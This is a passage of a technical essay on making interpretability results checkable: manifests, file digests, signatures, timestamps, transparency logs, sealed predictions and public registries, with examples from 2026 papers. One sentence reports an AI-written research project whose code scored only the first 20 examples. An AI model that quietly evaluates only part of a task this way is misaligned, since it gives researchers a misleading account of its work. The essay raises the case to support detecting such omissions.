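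Details as small as tokenizer settings and token positions have already produced a false finding. In *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, Balogh (2026) trained SAEs to respond more evenly to small changes in a sentence, such as "3 doses" becoming "8 doses". Programs usually run sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with filler tokens. If a three-token sentence is padded to eight positions, counted from zero, its last real token is at position 2 when the filler follows the sentence and at position 7 when the filler comes first. A script that always reads position 2 therefore reads filler when the padding is on the left. Gemma 2 pads on the left, and Balogh attributes an apparent plateau in one of the main measures to reading that model at a fixed position, not to the model itself. The published analyses use the attention mask, a list that marks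 which tokens are real, to find the last real token.

Layer numbers can be ambiguous even in careful work. Balogh says the GPT-2 small data comes from layer 12, but the model's layers run from 0 to 11 when counted from zero. Layer 12 could mean the last layer, counted from one, or the last entry in the list of internal states that Hugging Face's transformers library returns. That list has 13 entries because it starts with the input embeddings, and its last entry has passed through an extra normalisation step. A reader can find the answer in the released code, but listing the hook point's name in a manifest would make that search unnecessary.

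The ablation method belongs in the manifest because a paper's main result can depend on it. The indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues described keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a review of published interpretability claims, stresses that this figure is specific to mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. Setting the output to zero instead can give a different percentage.

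The manifest should also record the number of prompts and how the researcher arrived at it. Bai and colleagues found an AI-written project whose code scored only the first 20 examples, an omission that a recorded count would have exposed. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers may watch an evaluation while it runs or steer it towards suspected failures. Readers then can't easily tell from a single reported effect whether the result is stable or depends on a finite sample and on choices made during the evaluation. If the researcher stopped at 500 pairs because head 9.9 had just moved into first place, the manifest should record that.

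A seed does not guarantee the same random numbers on another machine. Plascencia (2026) took unusual care over this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, which tested whether SAEs recover known features from synthetic data. All randomness comes from one published seed, 20260805, with separate streams for separate purposes. The program draws the starting weights on the CPU in 64-bit precision before converting them, so the choice of GPU cannot affect them. Training uses 32-bit numbers with TF32 switched off. TF32 is a mode of NVIDIA chips that speeds up multiplication by keeping 10 bits of each number's fraction instead of 23, so rerunning the code with it on would change the arithmetic. The paper also names the GPU and the exact PyTorch version.

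The commit identifies a version saved in Git, but the computer runs the files on disk. If the researcher edits `patch.py`, runs it without committing the change and then records the latest commit, her manifest points to the code before the edit. The stricter of the two manifests in Hemimy's project therefore records whether the working copy had uncommitted changes. The simplest policy is to refuse to build a manifest until the researcher has committed everything. Hashing `patch.py` itself, as in the example, is a second safeguard. The commit is also of little use if outsiders cannot look it up. Hemimy's first validation used commits from a private development history that is not in the public repositories.

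Timestamps cause the same trouble in a manifest as in `results.json`. runseal, a small Python library for provenance records, builds an identifier for each run from the digests of its data, configuration, code and environment. An early version also included the current time, which gave identical runs different identifiers, so the developer moved the time to a separate field. Now, if two runs have the same identifier but different results, the researcher knows that something she did not record affected the outcome.

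A program should fill in as many fields as it can by measuring them. vst-bench-ml hashes its own output files, but it relies on the separate program that runs the plugin to report its own digests. If that program reports a wrong digest, the error goes into the manifest and passes every later integrity check. Text the researcher types by hand, such as the description of the corruption, has the same weakness.

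### Existing designs

None of the projects below is large or old. Each of them ties together different things:

| Project | What it ties together | Size and age |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMechInterp | Test rules, claims and measurements | One team; bundle specification 1.0 |
| Hemimy | Audio files, run logs and software identities | One author; version 0.1.1 dates from September 2026 |
| Plascencia | Result files and digests of the datasets | One author; 2026 |
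| Balogh | Result files and the tables and figures based on them | One author; August 2026 |

AutoMechInterp is the only one designed as a common format for interpretability claims. Its bundle has four files. `protocol.yaml` specifies, before the evaluation, the model and task, the grid of measurements to make, the controls, and the thresholds for passing. `hypothesis.jsonl` has one claim per line, with a stable identifier, the component's type and location, and the direction of the expected effect. AutoMechInterp's *Concepts* defines seven component types, from attention heads down to single neurons and SAE features. `evaluation_result.json` contains the raw measurements, and `manifest.json` contains the SHA-256 digests.

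An evaluator program then applies checks, called gates, for causal effect, controls, robustness, statistics and integrity. Each gate returns `pass`, `fail` or `not_evaluated`. For head 9.9, a control might be to patch randomly chosen heads. If those heads moved the answer as much as head 9.9 did, the result would contradict the claim. If the researcher never patched them, the evidence would be missing. The two cases call for different follow-up work, but AutoMechInterp does not always distinguish them. According to its *Submitting A Claim Bundle*, a claim without its confirmatory data fails a gate called `confirmatory_present`, even though nothing in the data contradicts the claim.

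The evaluator uses the gate results to assign one of AutoMechInterp's five tiers: confirmed across models, confirmed in one model, causally tested but unstable, suggestive, or rejected. Checking that the bundle is intact does not establish that a pass supports the claim. The review command can repeat the evaluation, three times in the documented example, and report whether the outcomes agree. These repeats reuse the measurements stored in the bundle, so they test the evaluator and not the experiment. Someone could make up the measurements and still build a bundle with matching digests and perfect agreement. AutoMechInterp's *Standards and Governance* describes the project as a single-team benchmark, with a plan to bring in several laboratories.

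vst-bench-ml has nothing to do with interpretability, but it deals more thoroughly with runs that go wrong. Its core package writes the sounds it keeps to `records.jsonl` and the sounds it drops or fails to produce to `failures.jsonl`. The manifest lists both logs and every audio file by path, byte count and SHA-256 digest, and it also gives the number of outcomes of each kind. A checker can compare those counts with the logs without owning the plugin. Someone who deletes an embarrassing line from `failures.jsonl` must therefore also change its digest, its byte count, the totals and the manifest's own digest.

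The failure log in the core logs has no closing entry for runs that succeeded. A companion repository adds these entries for one test plugin. It takes an independent trace from the program that ran the plugin, adds one entry for every attempt that produced a kept sound, and seals the full list in a second, stricter manifest. Hemimy tested this on one type of Mac with four plugin settings and two musical inputs. Two runs gave the same eight audio digests, and the checks rejected all twelve deliberately faulty cases, including a corrupted sound file and an incomplete log. The companion requires an empty failure log when it builds the full list, so nobody has yet demonstrated it on a dataset in which some runs failed.

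Plascencia provides digests instead of the data itself. The paper reports 200 SAE training runs, 20 for each of ten settings, none of which recovered all the known features. Each setting has a result file with SHA-256 digests of the data, and a reader can regenerate the data from the seed and compare. A match confirms that the reader has the same data. A repository's files and digests should also be listed together in one machine-readable place, because written descriptions can conflict. In one passage, Plascencia promises the initial and final checkpoints (saved weights) for all 200 runs, but the next paragraph lists both checkpoints for only five settings and the final one for a sixth, which would leave 80 runs without any. A manifest of the repository would show which passage is correct.

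Balogh's archive includes a manifest that links result files to the tables and figures in the paper. Readers can use it to find which file a printed number came from, which they can't do with digests alone. This is useful because the paper rounds to three decimals, while the result files contain the full values. Balogh warns that an entry of 0.000 means a small value, not exactly zero. The invented researcher could add the same kind of link with one more field, connecting the sentence about head 9.9 to the entry `"9.9"` in `results.json`. Such a manifest needs a digest next to each file name so that readers can detect later changes.

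A good manifest for an interpretability result would combine AutoMechInterp's fixed rules, Hemimy's failure log and byte counts, Plascencia's digests of regenerated data, and Balogh's links to the paper. This wouldn't take much work, because a script can fill in most of the fields.

### Files and runs that the manifest does not list

A manifest protects only the files it lists, and people tend to list the obvious ones. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) observe in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers routinely verify model weights but leave templates, configuration files and wrapper code weakly protected. The same habit causes trouble in interpretability, because a chat model receives each prompt inside a template that marks whose turn it is. If someone changes the template, the model reads different tokens and its internal values change, but the digest of the weights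 still matches.

Software that collects files automatically can also miss files that matter. When runseal hashes a code folder, it includes only files that end in `.py`. A prompt template in a text file can therefore change without affecting that digest, unless the user also passes it to the library as data or configuration. AutoMechInterp warns that changes in libraries can alter an outcome, but its four required files don't include its record of the environment. They also don't include the optional file of results from other models, although the top tier depends on such evidence.

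An unlisted file can also do harm just by being in the folder. When Python runs `patch.py`, it looks for imported modules in the script's own folder first. A stray file called `numpy.py` there would be imported instead of the real NumPy library, and every listed digest would still match. A checker should therefore treat any file that the manifest doesn't list as an error, just like a listed file that is missing.

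Balogh's archive deliberately leaves out the SAE checkpoints, because the scripts retrain them on first use. This saves space, but a reader whose retrained SAE behaves differently cannot tell whether the training or the analysis is responsible. Including a 64-character digest of each original checkpoint would at least let the reader check whether the two SAEs are identical. *Source and artefact manifest* lists its deliberate exclusions, including the programs that produced the numbers, so that readers know what is missing. The `excluded` field in the example has the same purpose.

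Missing runs are harder to notice than missing files. Suppose the researcher tries 20 versions of her analysis, with different metrics and prompt sets, and publishes the one that gives a striking result. If each version has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The manifest for the published version would be complete and correct, and nothing in it would hint at the other 19.

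The log `runs.jsonl` addresses this. The script adds one line before each run starts and another when it ends:

```
{"config":"<digest>","event":"start","run":1}
{"event":"fail","reason":"out of memory","run":1}
{"config":"<digest>","event":"start","run":2}
{"event":"finish","results":"<digest>","run":2}
```

Writing the first line before the run leaves a start entry with no end entry in the log if the program crashes or the researcher stops it because she dislikes the early numbers.

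A plan can also reveal missing measurements. AutoMechInterp's protocol fixes the grid of measurements, so an evaluator can detect an empty cell. In the running example, 500 pairs and 146 runs per pair must give 73,000 rows, and a shorter `raw.csv` needs an explanation. Plascencia worked from a published problem with 165 settings, so readers can see that the main experiment covered only ten of them. But if a researcher drops an entire experiment along with its plan, the remaining files look complete.

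For the same reason, it is hard to prove from released files that something did not happen. Balogh tested the SAEs on 84 groups of sentence changes that were supposedly not used to train them. As evidence, Balogh notes that these groups appear in no training script, list of stored data or reported training result. Readers can check this, and it is better evidence than an assurance alone, but the check would miss a training run that nobody listed.

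A log on the researcher's own computer has a similar limit. Until someone else holds a copy of its digest, she can delete `runs.jsonl`, start a new one and build a clean manifest around it.

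## Signing, dating and sealing: who issued a result, and when

A manifest is as easy to replace as a hash printed beside a file. Someone who changes the score of head 9.6 can rehash the files and write a new `manifest.json`, so readers need to get the manifest's digest through a channel the forger does not control.

The easiest such route is for the researcher to print the digest of `manifest.json` in a footnote of the paper and keep the files on a website. Someone who breaks into the website cannot change the copies of the paper that readers have already downloaded. A printed digest covers only one version of the files, so the researcher will need another if she corrects an error later. It also does not protect against the researcher herself, who could have changed the files or her prediction at any time before printing the digest.

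### What a signature adds

Signing uses a pair of keys. The researcher keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Her program hashes the manifest and combines the digest with the private key to produce a signature, a short value that she releases with the files. Anyone can use the public key to check whether the signature matches the manifest. If a forger changes the manifest, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the private key. The same public key can verify every release she signs, including later corrections.

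A valid signature shows who produced a piece of content and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the content is true or complete. Kainan and Hershman (2026) make this point in *Agentic process evidence*, a design from the software company JFrog for signed logs of AI coding agents. Signing the records in their design also does not prevent anyone from deleting one entirely. If the researcher leaves `runs.jsonl`, her log of failed runs, out of her manifest and signs the rest, her signature will still be valid.

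A signature does not establish a date, because the signer can sign a file today that claims to be from January. It also identifies only a key, so readers still have to find out whose key it is. The traditional solution is to guard one private key for years and publish the matching public key somewhere prominent. This is hard for researchers, who lose laptops and change universities, and a thief who copies the private key can sign anything in its owner's name.

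### Signing a release with OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a signature format for machine-learning files, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A signature file contains a list of all the files with their digests, an optional section for notes, and one signature over the whole list. It sits beside the release, so nobody has to repackage the files. The format works with ordinary long-lived keys, an organisation's own certificates, or Sigstore, a free signing service that users can use without looking after a key. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 of the signing software, recommends Sigstore as the default.

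With Sigstore, signing the researcher's release folder goes like this:

1. The program hashes every file in the folder and writes the list of digests.
2. She logs in with an account that she already has, for instance at Google or GitHub. The account provider issues a token, a short signed statement of who has logged in.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that ties the key to her account. On the public service it expires after about ten minutes.
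4. The program signs the list and throws the private key away.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to a public transparency log and receives a proof that the log contains them.
6. It saves the signature, the certificate and the proof together in one file, called a bundle.

She types one command for all of this, and a checker types another:

```
model_signing sign release/

model_signing verify release/ \
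  --signature <signature file> \
  --identity "<her email address>" \
  --identity_provider "<account provider>"
```

The second command hashes the files again, compares the hashes with the list and checks the signature. It also checks that the signature was made during the few minutes when the certificate was valid. The certificate will have expired by the time most readers run the command, but the signature can still pass because the certificate only had to be valid at the time of signing.

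The checker has to supply the email address because a forger can sign the altered folder with his own account, producing a valid signature under the wrong name. The checker should take the address from the paper or a university page, not from the page that offers the files. A forger who can replace the files on that page can also replace the address, just as he could replace a digest printed beside the download.

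*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which presents a system for checking models as they load onto a graphics card, describes the bundle as three layers. The innermost layer is a statement that names the files and their digests. An envelope around it adds the signature, and the outermost layer adds the certificate or public key needed to check that signature. A check can therefore fail because the files have changed, because someone has edited the statement, or because the signature belongs to somebody else.

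Sigstore keeps the log mainly so that a company can spot releases that an employee signs in its name without permission. The researcher can watch the log for her own email address in the same way, in case somebody steals her password. But the entry is public and permanent, and it includes her address, so authors whose paper is under anonymous review should wait until the review is over before signing this way. They can timestamp their files in the meantime, because a timestamp doesn't require a name.

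### Putting a date on a digest

Researchers often point to a Git history as evidence that a plan came before the data. Git takes the date of a commit from the author's own computer, and the author can also set it by hand:

```
GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="2026-01-05T09:00:00Z" \
GIT_COMMITTER_DATE="2026-01-05T09:00:00Z" \
git commit -m "Freeze analysis plan"
```

Git protects the order of commits because each one includes the digest of the one before, so nobody can insert a plan into the middle of a history without changing every later digest. But the owner can rebuild the entire history with new dates. The rebuilt commits look like any others, so a reader who sees the repository for the first time will not notice.

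The date a hosting service received the files is better evidence. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a preregistered study of language models, relies on GitHub's activity log for this date. The study pushed its plan, a list of 100 test pairs and its code to a public repository before the first call to the models under study. After that, its software would not start a new stage if the code or the freeze record had changed. In the second phase, the software also checked that the public tag still pointed to the frozen commit. The freeze record uses MD5, for which anyone can produce collisions, but this weakness matters little because the push made the frozen files themselves public.

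A push record helps only while outsiders can see it. They can never see the record for a private repository, and the owner of a public repository can delete it. A deposit in a research archive is more durable because the archive sets the date and does not let authors quietly replace a file.

A timestamp authority supplies a date without receiving the file at all. Under RFC 3161, an IETF standard from 2001, the researcher sends the authority a digest, and the authority returns a token, which is a signed statement that it received this digest at this time. The widely installed program OpenSSL can make the request and check the answer:

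```
openssl ts -query -data manifest.json -sha256 -cert -out request.tsq
curl -H "Content-Type: application/timestamp-query" \
  --data-binary @request.tsq <authority's address> -o token.tsr
openssl ts -verify -data manifest.json -in token.tsr -CAfile <root certificate>
```

Backdating a token would require the authority's help or its private key. Getting tokens from two unrelated authorities takes a few more seconds and makes collusion much less plausible.

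OpenTimestamps removes the need to trust a single timestamping authority. Its servers combine digests from many users into one and write it to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger copied across thousands of computers. The researcher runs `ots stamp manifest.json` and gets a small proof file that connects the manifest's digest to a particular block. To move the date back, someone would have to redo the computation behind every later block. The proof usually takes hours to complete, and the time in a block can be wrong by an hour or two, so the proof can date a result to the month but not to the hour.

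| Evidence | Who sets the date | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commit date | The author's computer | The author |
| Push record | The code host | The host, for as long as the record is visible |
| Archive deposit | The archive | The archive |
| RFC 3161 token | A timestamp authority | The authority's clock and key |
| OpenTimestamps | Bitcoin's block times | No single party |
| Transparency log | The log's operator or a timestamp authority | The operator, with others watching |

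Every method in the table shows that the file existed by a certain date, but not what its author already knew when writing it. The researcher could run her experiment on Monday, write a "prediction" of the result on Tuesday and get a valid timestamp on Wednesday.

To rule this out, the prediction has to concern data that did not exist on Wednesday. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims about shrunken models, fixed one of its decision rules before its first compressed model existed. It also discloses which data its authors had already accessed when they registered their plan. In the running example, the researcher can create new data on demand. In her plan, she specifies a future output of a public randomness beacon (a service that publishes an unpredictable number at regular intervals) as the seed for 500 new sentence pairs. Nobody can run GPT-2 small on those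 sentences before the beacon publishes the seed, and afterwards any reader can generate the same ones. She may have tried similar sentences earlier, which is a legitimate way to arrive at a good prediction.

### How a transparency log proves that it contains an entry

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Logs arrange the digests in a Merkle tree so that a reader can confirm an entry is there without downloading the entire list.

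Take a log with eight entries. The operator hashes each entry, which gives L₁ to L₈, then hashes neighbouring values together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until only one value is left, the root. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends three values: L₄, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3 herself to get L₃ and then calculates

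$$N_{34} = h(L_3 \,\|\, L_4)$$

$$N_{1\text{–}4} = h(N_{12} \,\|\, N_{34})$$

$$R = h(N_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, N_{5\text{–}8})$$

where *h* is SHA-256 and ‖ joins two values. If *R* equals the root that the operator has signed and published, entry 3 is in the log. Real logs also put one extra byte in front of the data before hashing, with a different value for entries and for pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

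Each doubling of the log adds one value to the proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, the proof for a log with a million entries needs at most 20 values of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The complete list of digests would take up 32 megabytes. For a billion entries, the proof grows to 30 values, or 960 bytes.

The root changes whenever the operator adds an entry, so a reader who saved last month's root can ask for a second short proof that the current log still contains everything in the old one. If the operator has deleted or altered an old entry, no such proof exists. A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing one to the researcher and the other to everyone else. Independent monitors guard against this by collecting signed roots from different places and comparing them.

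The tree itself does not establish when an entry was added. In older versions of Sigstore's log, the operator vouched for the time of each entry, while the newer version relies on RFC 3161 timestamp authorities.

Merkle trees are also useful for hashing large models. An ordinary hash processes a file from beginning to end, which Gan and Ghodsi report takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL (about 1.6 billion parameters). A tree lets a GPU hash many blocks at once, and their system checked models up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline. A tree can also give each layer its own digest, so someone who has fine-tuned only the last layers of a model can show that the others are unchanged.

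### Sealing a prediction

A preregistration is a prediction and an analysis plan that a researcher fixes before the data exist or before she reads them. In most cases she can publish the plan itself. Publishing only its digest makes sense if the plan has to stay secret for a while, perhaps because a rival group is working on the same question or because the people who label the outputs should not know what she expects. After the experiment she releases the file, and readers check it against the digest.

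A plain hash cannot hide a prediction as short as "head 9.9", because a rival can simply try every head:

```
import hashlib

sealed = "<the digest she published>"
for layer in range(12):
    for head in range(12):
        guess = f"head {layer}.{head}"
        if hashlib.sha256(guess.encode()).hexdigest() == sealed:
            print(guess)
```

The loop takes a fraction of a second. A longer plan is no safer if the rival knows the wording from her earlier work and only the head is new. The long random string that prevents this is called a salt, and she hashes it together with the prediction:

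```
{"prediction":"head 9.9","salt":"<64 random hex digits>"}
```

The rival would now have to try 144 × 2^256 combinations. A salt of four decimal digits would leave only 1.44 million, which a laptop could try in seconds. The salt does not let the researcher change her prediction later, because finding another salt and head with the same digest would require a collision in SHA-256. She has to keep the salt safe, because without it she cannot prove what she predicted.

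Keeping the prediction and the salt in separate JSON fields also matters, because it shows where the prediction ends. If she just added the salt to the end of the prediction, "head 1.1" with the salt "0c4f" and "head 1.10" with the salt "c4f" would both produce the text "head 1.10c4f", and she could later claim to have predicted either head.

Before sealing anything, she has to write a prediction that someone else can score. "Head 9.9 matters most" is too vague, but she could predict that head 9.9 will have the highest patching score on the 500 new pairs, by the formula in the manifest, and will lead the next head by at least 0.03. She should also state in the plan when the test does not count, for example if the clean and corrupted runs differ too little for the score to be meaningful.

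### Why all seals must be public

A reader can't tell from a genuine seal how many others exist. The researcher could timestamp 144 files, each naming a different head, and publish only the correct one after the experiment. Its signature, date and digest would all pass verification, even though the prediction would be worthless as evidence.

A less blatant version can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose she seals 20 predictions over a year, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%, as with the 20 versions of an analysis behind a single manifest. If she reports only the success, the forecast looks impressive, but if all 20 seals are public, readers can see that she had one hit in 20, which is what luck alone would produce on average. They can also ask for a stricter threshold. If each prediction has only a 0.25% chance of passing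 by luck, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes falls to about 4.9%.

The simplest way to make the number of predictions public is to put them all in one file. If a project adds predictions over time, each new seal can include a running number and the digest of the previous seal, so that a missing seal leaves a visible gap. *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026), which tests software for quantum computers, uses such a chain, in which each freeze of the analysis includes a reference to the one it replaces. The frozen manifest also contains the rule for deciding which defects count, so nobody can reword it after seeing the results.

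The owner of a chain can keep a second one that she never mentions, and the first chain won't reveal it. This is riskier for her if she registers her plans under her own name in a public registry, because colleagues can see everything else she has registered there. An OpenTimestamps proof contains no name, so it is good evidence of a date but doesn't help anyone find the other 19 predictions.

### What five papers from 2026 allow outsiders to check

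Researchers have begun to use these methods, but how much an outsider can check varies widely. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) examined how small language models learn a grammatical rule and then lose it during training. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured which parts of a simple bookkeeping task a model gets wrong over 400 steps. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) examined whether automatic searches for better prompts and settings improve a model's answers. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) changed models' internal values to correct their decisions about using tools. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) looked for physical quantities inside networks trained on simulated fluid flow.

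| Paper | What an outsider can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | The outcomes of all 42 registered predictions, against the released plan | That nobody read the data before fixing each prediction |
| Serval | Eleven sealed documents against their digests, and the order of the commits | The commit dates, and when he looked at results |
| Xu and Chen | The released plans against their digests, and the outside date of the fourth | The freeze times of the first three |
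| Li and Li | With the seeds and digests, that the random controls are the ones fixed in advance | That nobody used the test questions earlier |
| Modgil | The code that guards the test data, and the model digests | That he never read the data with another program |

Serval is the most explicit about dates. He writes that a hash proves a document has not changed since he hashed it, but not when he hashed it. He relies on his Git history for the timing, which dates the plan for one set of experiments to 22:41 on 12 August 2026 and the first data to 23:58. Both times come from his own machines, although he mirrors the repository on GitHub. He reports that he made one seal after reading the table of results it concerned, so he describes that test as developed on preliminary data rather than preregistered. He also discloses that he and his assistants looked at the results of one experiment three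 times while its sister experiment was still running, which a hash could not have revealed.

His paper prints the first 16 hexadecimal digits of each digest, which is 64 bits. An author could find two different plans with the same 16 digits in about 2^32 (four billion) attempts, which a single computer can make in an afternoon. A reader should therefore compare the full digests.

Xu and Chen give the freeze times of their first three studies to the second, for instance 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026. But only their private repository records these times, and they say that nobody has independently timestamped the freezes. They released the plans together with the paper, whose appendix gives the digests. The digests match the plans, but this doesn't show when Xu and Chen froze the plans, because the digests would also match if they had produced both the day before release. The printed digests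 are more useful for files that Xu and Chen have not released yet, because any change to those files can now be detected.

They registered their fourth plan on the Open Science Framework, a public site for research plans, so its date comes from a third party. In it, they promised to commit lists of "render hashes", which presumably identify the exact prompts, before the first call on the replication data. They didn't, and they recorded the deviation only after an independent review, when they already knew the results. They now present everything in the fourth study as descriptive, which is a weaker claim than they make for their other studies. Outsiders can see why only because the plan is public.

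Li and Sreedhar offer the best protection against selective reporting. Their ledger lists 42 predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. They had decided in advance to count a prediction as unscoreable if a measurement did not work properly or if an edit to the training data also damaged unrelated skills. One such edit was meant to destroy the grammatical rule and did so in all three training runs, but in two of them it also damaged two other skills. They therefore counted the prediction as unscoreable, although it would otherwise have passed.

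They claim that the released plan and its Git tag let a reader verify that each prediction came before its data. This is too strong unless a push record or another outside date supports the tag. Even an outside date would not be enough for every prediction, because some of the data were older than the plan. They tested four of the predictions on the public Pythia models, which had been available for years, and one other model. A timestamp on the plan cannot show that nobody had already scored the Pythia models.

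A plan fixed in advance can still be vague, mistaken or incomplete. Li and Sreedhar predicted that unrelated skills would stay "within noise" of their usual level, and had to decide at the scoring stage that this meant within 0.05. Serval's plan for one experiment specified a statistical test for independent groups, although both conditions used the same random seeds. He reports both the planned test and the correct one, and the result holds under both. For 24 other tests, he applied a correction for multiple comparisons, and 7 of the 15 results that had looked significant remained so. When he grouped the tests by claim, 11 remained significant, but he chose the groups after seeing the first correction and treats the grouped results as secondary. The plan should also specify how tests will be grouped.

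Li and Li and Modgil also rely on single-use test sets, which are held-out data that a researcher promises to open only once, after finalizing the analysis. Both papers call these sets "sealed", but a digest can't show that nobody has looked at the data, only that nobody has changed it.

Li and Li compared each of three interventions with 59 random changes of the same strength. None of the random changes did as well, which gives a p-value of 1/60, or about 0.017. They recorded the hashes of the random changes before opening the test set, so they could not redraw them afterwards without changing the hashes. If 2% of all random changes would beat the real one, a set of 59 would still contain no winner about 30% of the time (0.98^59 ≈ 0.30), and a few redraws would probably produce such a set. However, the test questions come from a public benchmark, so Li and Li could have tried the interventions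 on them at any time.

Modgil built the restriction into the software for two of his three studies. The program that loads the test data will not run unless the frozen evaluation script has called it and the plan is committed and unchanged. He also committed the SHA-256 digest of every model before testing it. The loading check protects well against accidents, such as an old script reading the wrong folder, but the owner of the computer can still open the files with another program or delete the check.

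He also trained new models for the main tests in those two studies. In the second study, he expected an extra training term to reduce the prominence of one quantity inside the networks by at least 0.20 on his scale. In one of the two comparisons the drop was only 0.149, so the hypothesis failed. The older models, from which he had derived the hypothesis, showed a drop of 0.262 on the same test data, so the hypothesis would have passed that comparison if he had used new test data without training new models.

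A single-use test set is most convincing when someone other than the researcher holds the data and returns only the scores. Li and Sreedhar have come close to another solution. They trained 18 more models from seeds they had set aside beforehand, registered two predictions about them, and say they have not looked at the results. Outsiders cannot verify that they haven't looked, but the code and settings are public and one training run takes about 30 minutes on a single graphics card, so a reader could train models from the same seeds and score both predictions before Li and Sreedhar do.

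## Publishing in a registry: what exists and how to choose

The researcher now has a signed and dated folder, but it is still on her own computer. If she puts it on her university page, the link will probably break when she changes jobs. A registry is a public, searchable collection in which each result or artifact has its own identifier. For her result to stay checkable, the registry should:

- give the entry a permanent identifier, so that a link printed in the paper still works years later;
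- keep every version, so that a correction adds files instead of overwriting the old ones;
- link each claim to its evidence, if possible down to the file and the number;
- show corrections and withdrawals to anyone who follows the old link;
- accept negative results, such as a head that turned out not to matter;
- have a plan for its own closure, such as copies held by another institution.

Displaying digests makes a registry's longevity less critical, because a reader who has the digest can check a copy from any source if the registry closes.

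### Where interpretability results go now

Neuronpedia is an open-source website for exploring and steering the internals of AI models. Johnny Lin created it, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. By its own account, it holds over five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, and users can search more than 50 million features and vectors. It hosts circuit graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its answer to a particular prompt, and Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's large set of sparse autoencoders. Each feature has a page with the texts that activate it most strongly and the output words it promotes.

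Every feature page on Neuronpedia has its own link, which typically names the model, the SAE and the feature's number. The link doesn't depend on the page's contents, so it would stay the same if someone replaced the explanation or recomputed the example texts. Neuronpedia's home page shows no digests and gives no rule for recording such changes. Two of the releases listed there have "Under Peer Review" in place of author names, and a reader can't tell how old that label is. Updating an explanation often improves it, but the page then no longer matches a paper that discussed the old one. Neuronpedia offers exports of its data, so a researcher who relies on a feature can save the export, hash it and deposit it with her own files.

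The Hugging Face Hub, where most open model weights are published, stores each model or dataset in a Git repository. A link containing the branch name `main` leads to the latest version, so citing a fixed version requires a link with a commit identifier. *Provenance and evidence boundary*, a page from an attempt to reproduce a machine-learning paper, cites a list of claims by commit. It also records when the list was captured and its ETag, an identifier that a server sends with a file. This ETag has 40 hexadecimal digits because the Hub uses Git's SHA-1 identifiers for small files. For large files such as weights, the Hub displays a SHA-256 digest.

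Anyone who noted the commit will notice a change. The owner can still delete the repository, make it private or rewrite its history, which would break links to that commit. The Hugging Face Hub can also issue a DOI, a permanent identifier of the kind journals use. The owner then needs Hugging Face's help to delete or hide the repository.

Leaderboards record how well methods perform. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), has one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that locate a concept in a model's internal values. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used both. The tasks include the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small, with a private test set of 1,000 sentences whose names and objects do not appear in the public training or test data. To enter the circuit track, a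 team uploaded its circuits to a Hub repository and submitted the link with a name for its method. The upload could contain either one importance score per component or nine circuits, containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* page, teams could submit up to twice a week, which limited how often they could adjust a method to the hidden data.

The benchmark first calculates the faithfulness of each circuit *C*:

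$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here *m* is a logit difference, *N* is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. One of the two final scores measures how far *f* is from 1 across the circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The method Isolating Path Effects scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on a Qwen model, where choosing components at random scored 0.72. The results table includes both of the method's scores, so readers can see where it fails. But a team whose method failed everywhere could still decide not to enter. Four teams entered the competition with ten methods.

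A team can change its repository after the benchmark has scored it, so the submitted link must contain a commit to tie the score to the files that were scored. The scoring software can change too. In August 2025 the source folder of mib-bench's *leaderboard* had 108 commits in its history, and one of the latest was a fix for submissions on one of the tasks. The history is public, but a reader also needs to know which commit produced a given score. Outsiders can't recompute the private scores, though they can run the same circuits on the public test set and look for a suspicious gap between the two sets of scores.

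A method's high rank is also weak evidence for any one claim made with it. AutoMechInterp's *Compared To MIB* points out that a claim can fail its controls even if it comes from a top-ranked method, and can pass them all even if the method is mediocre. MIB has no place to register an individual claim such as "Head 9.9 matters most".

ARBOR (Analysis of Reasoning Behavior through Open Research) is better suited to unfinished work. According to Northeastern University's *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*, anyone can contribute to it through discussion boards on GitHub. Participants post research questions about reasoning models, look for collaborators and share partial results, which can include negative ones. GitHub marks edited posts and keeps their earlier wording, but a maintainer can delete a whole discussion. The boards are therefore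 more useful for finding out what people have tried than as evidence to cite in a paper.

### What happened to Papers with Code

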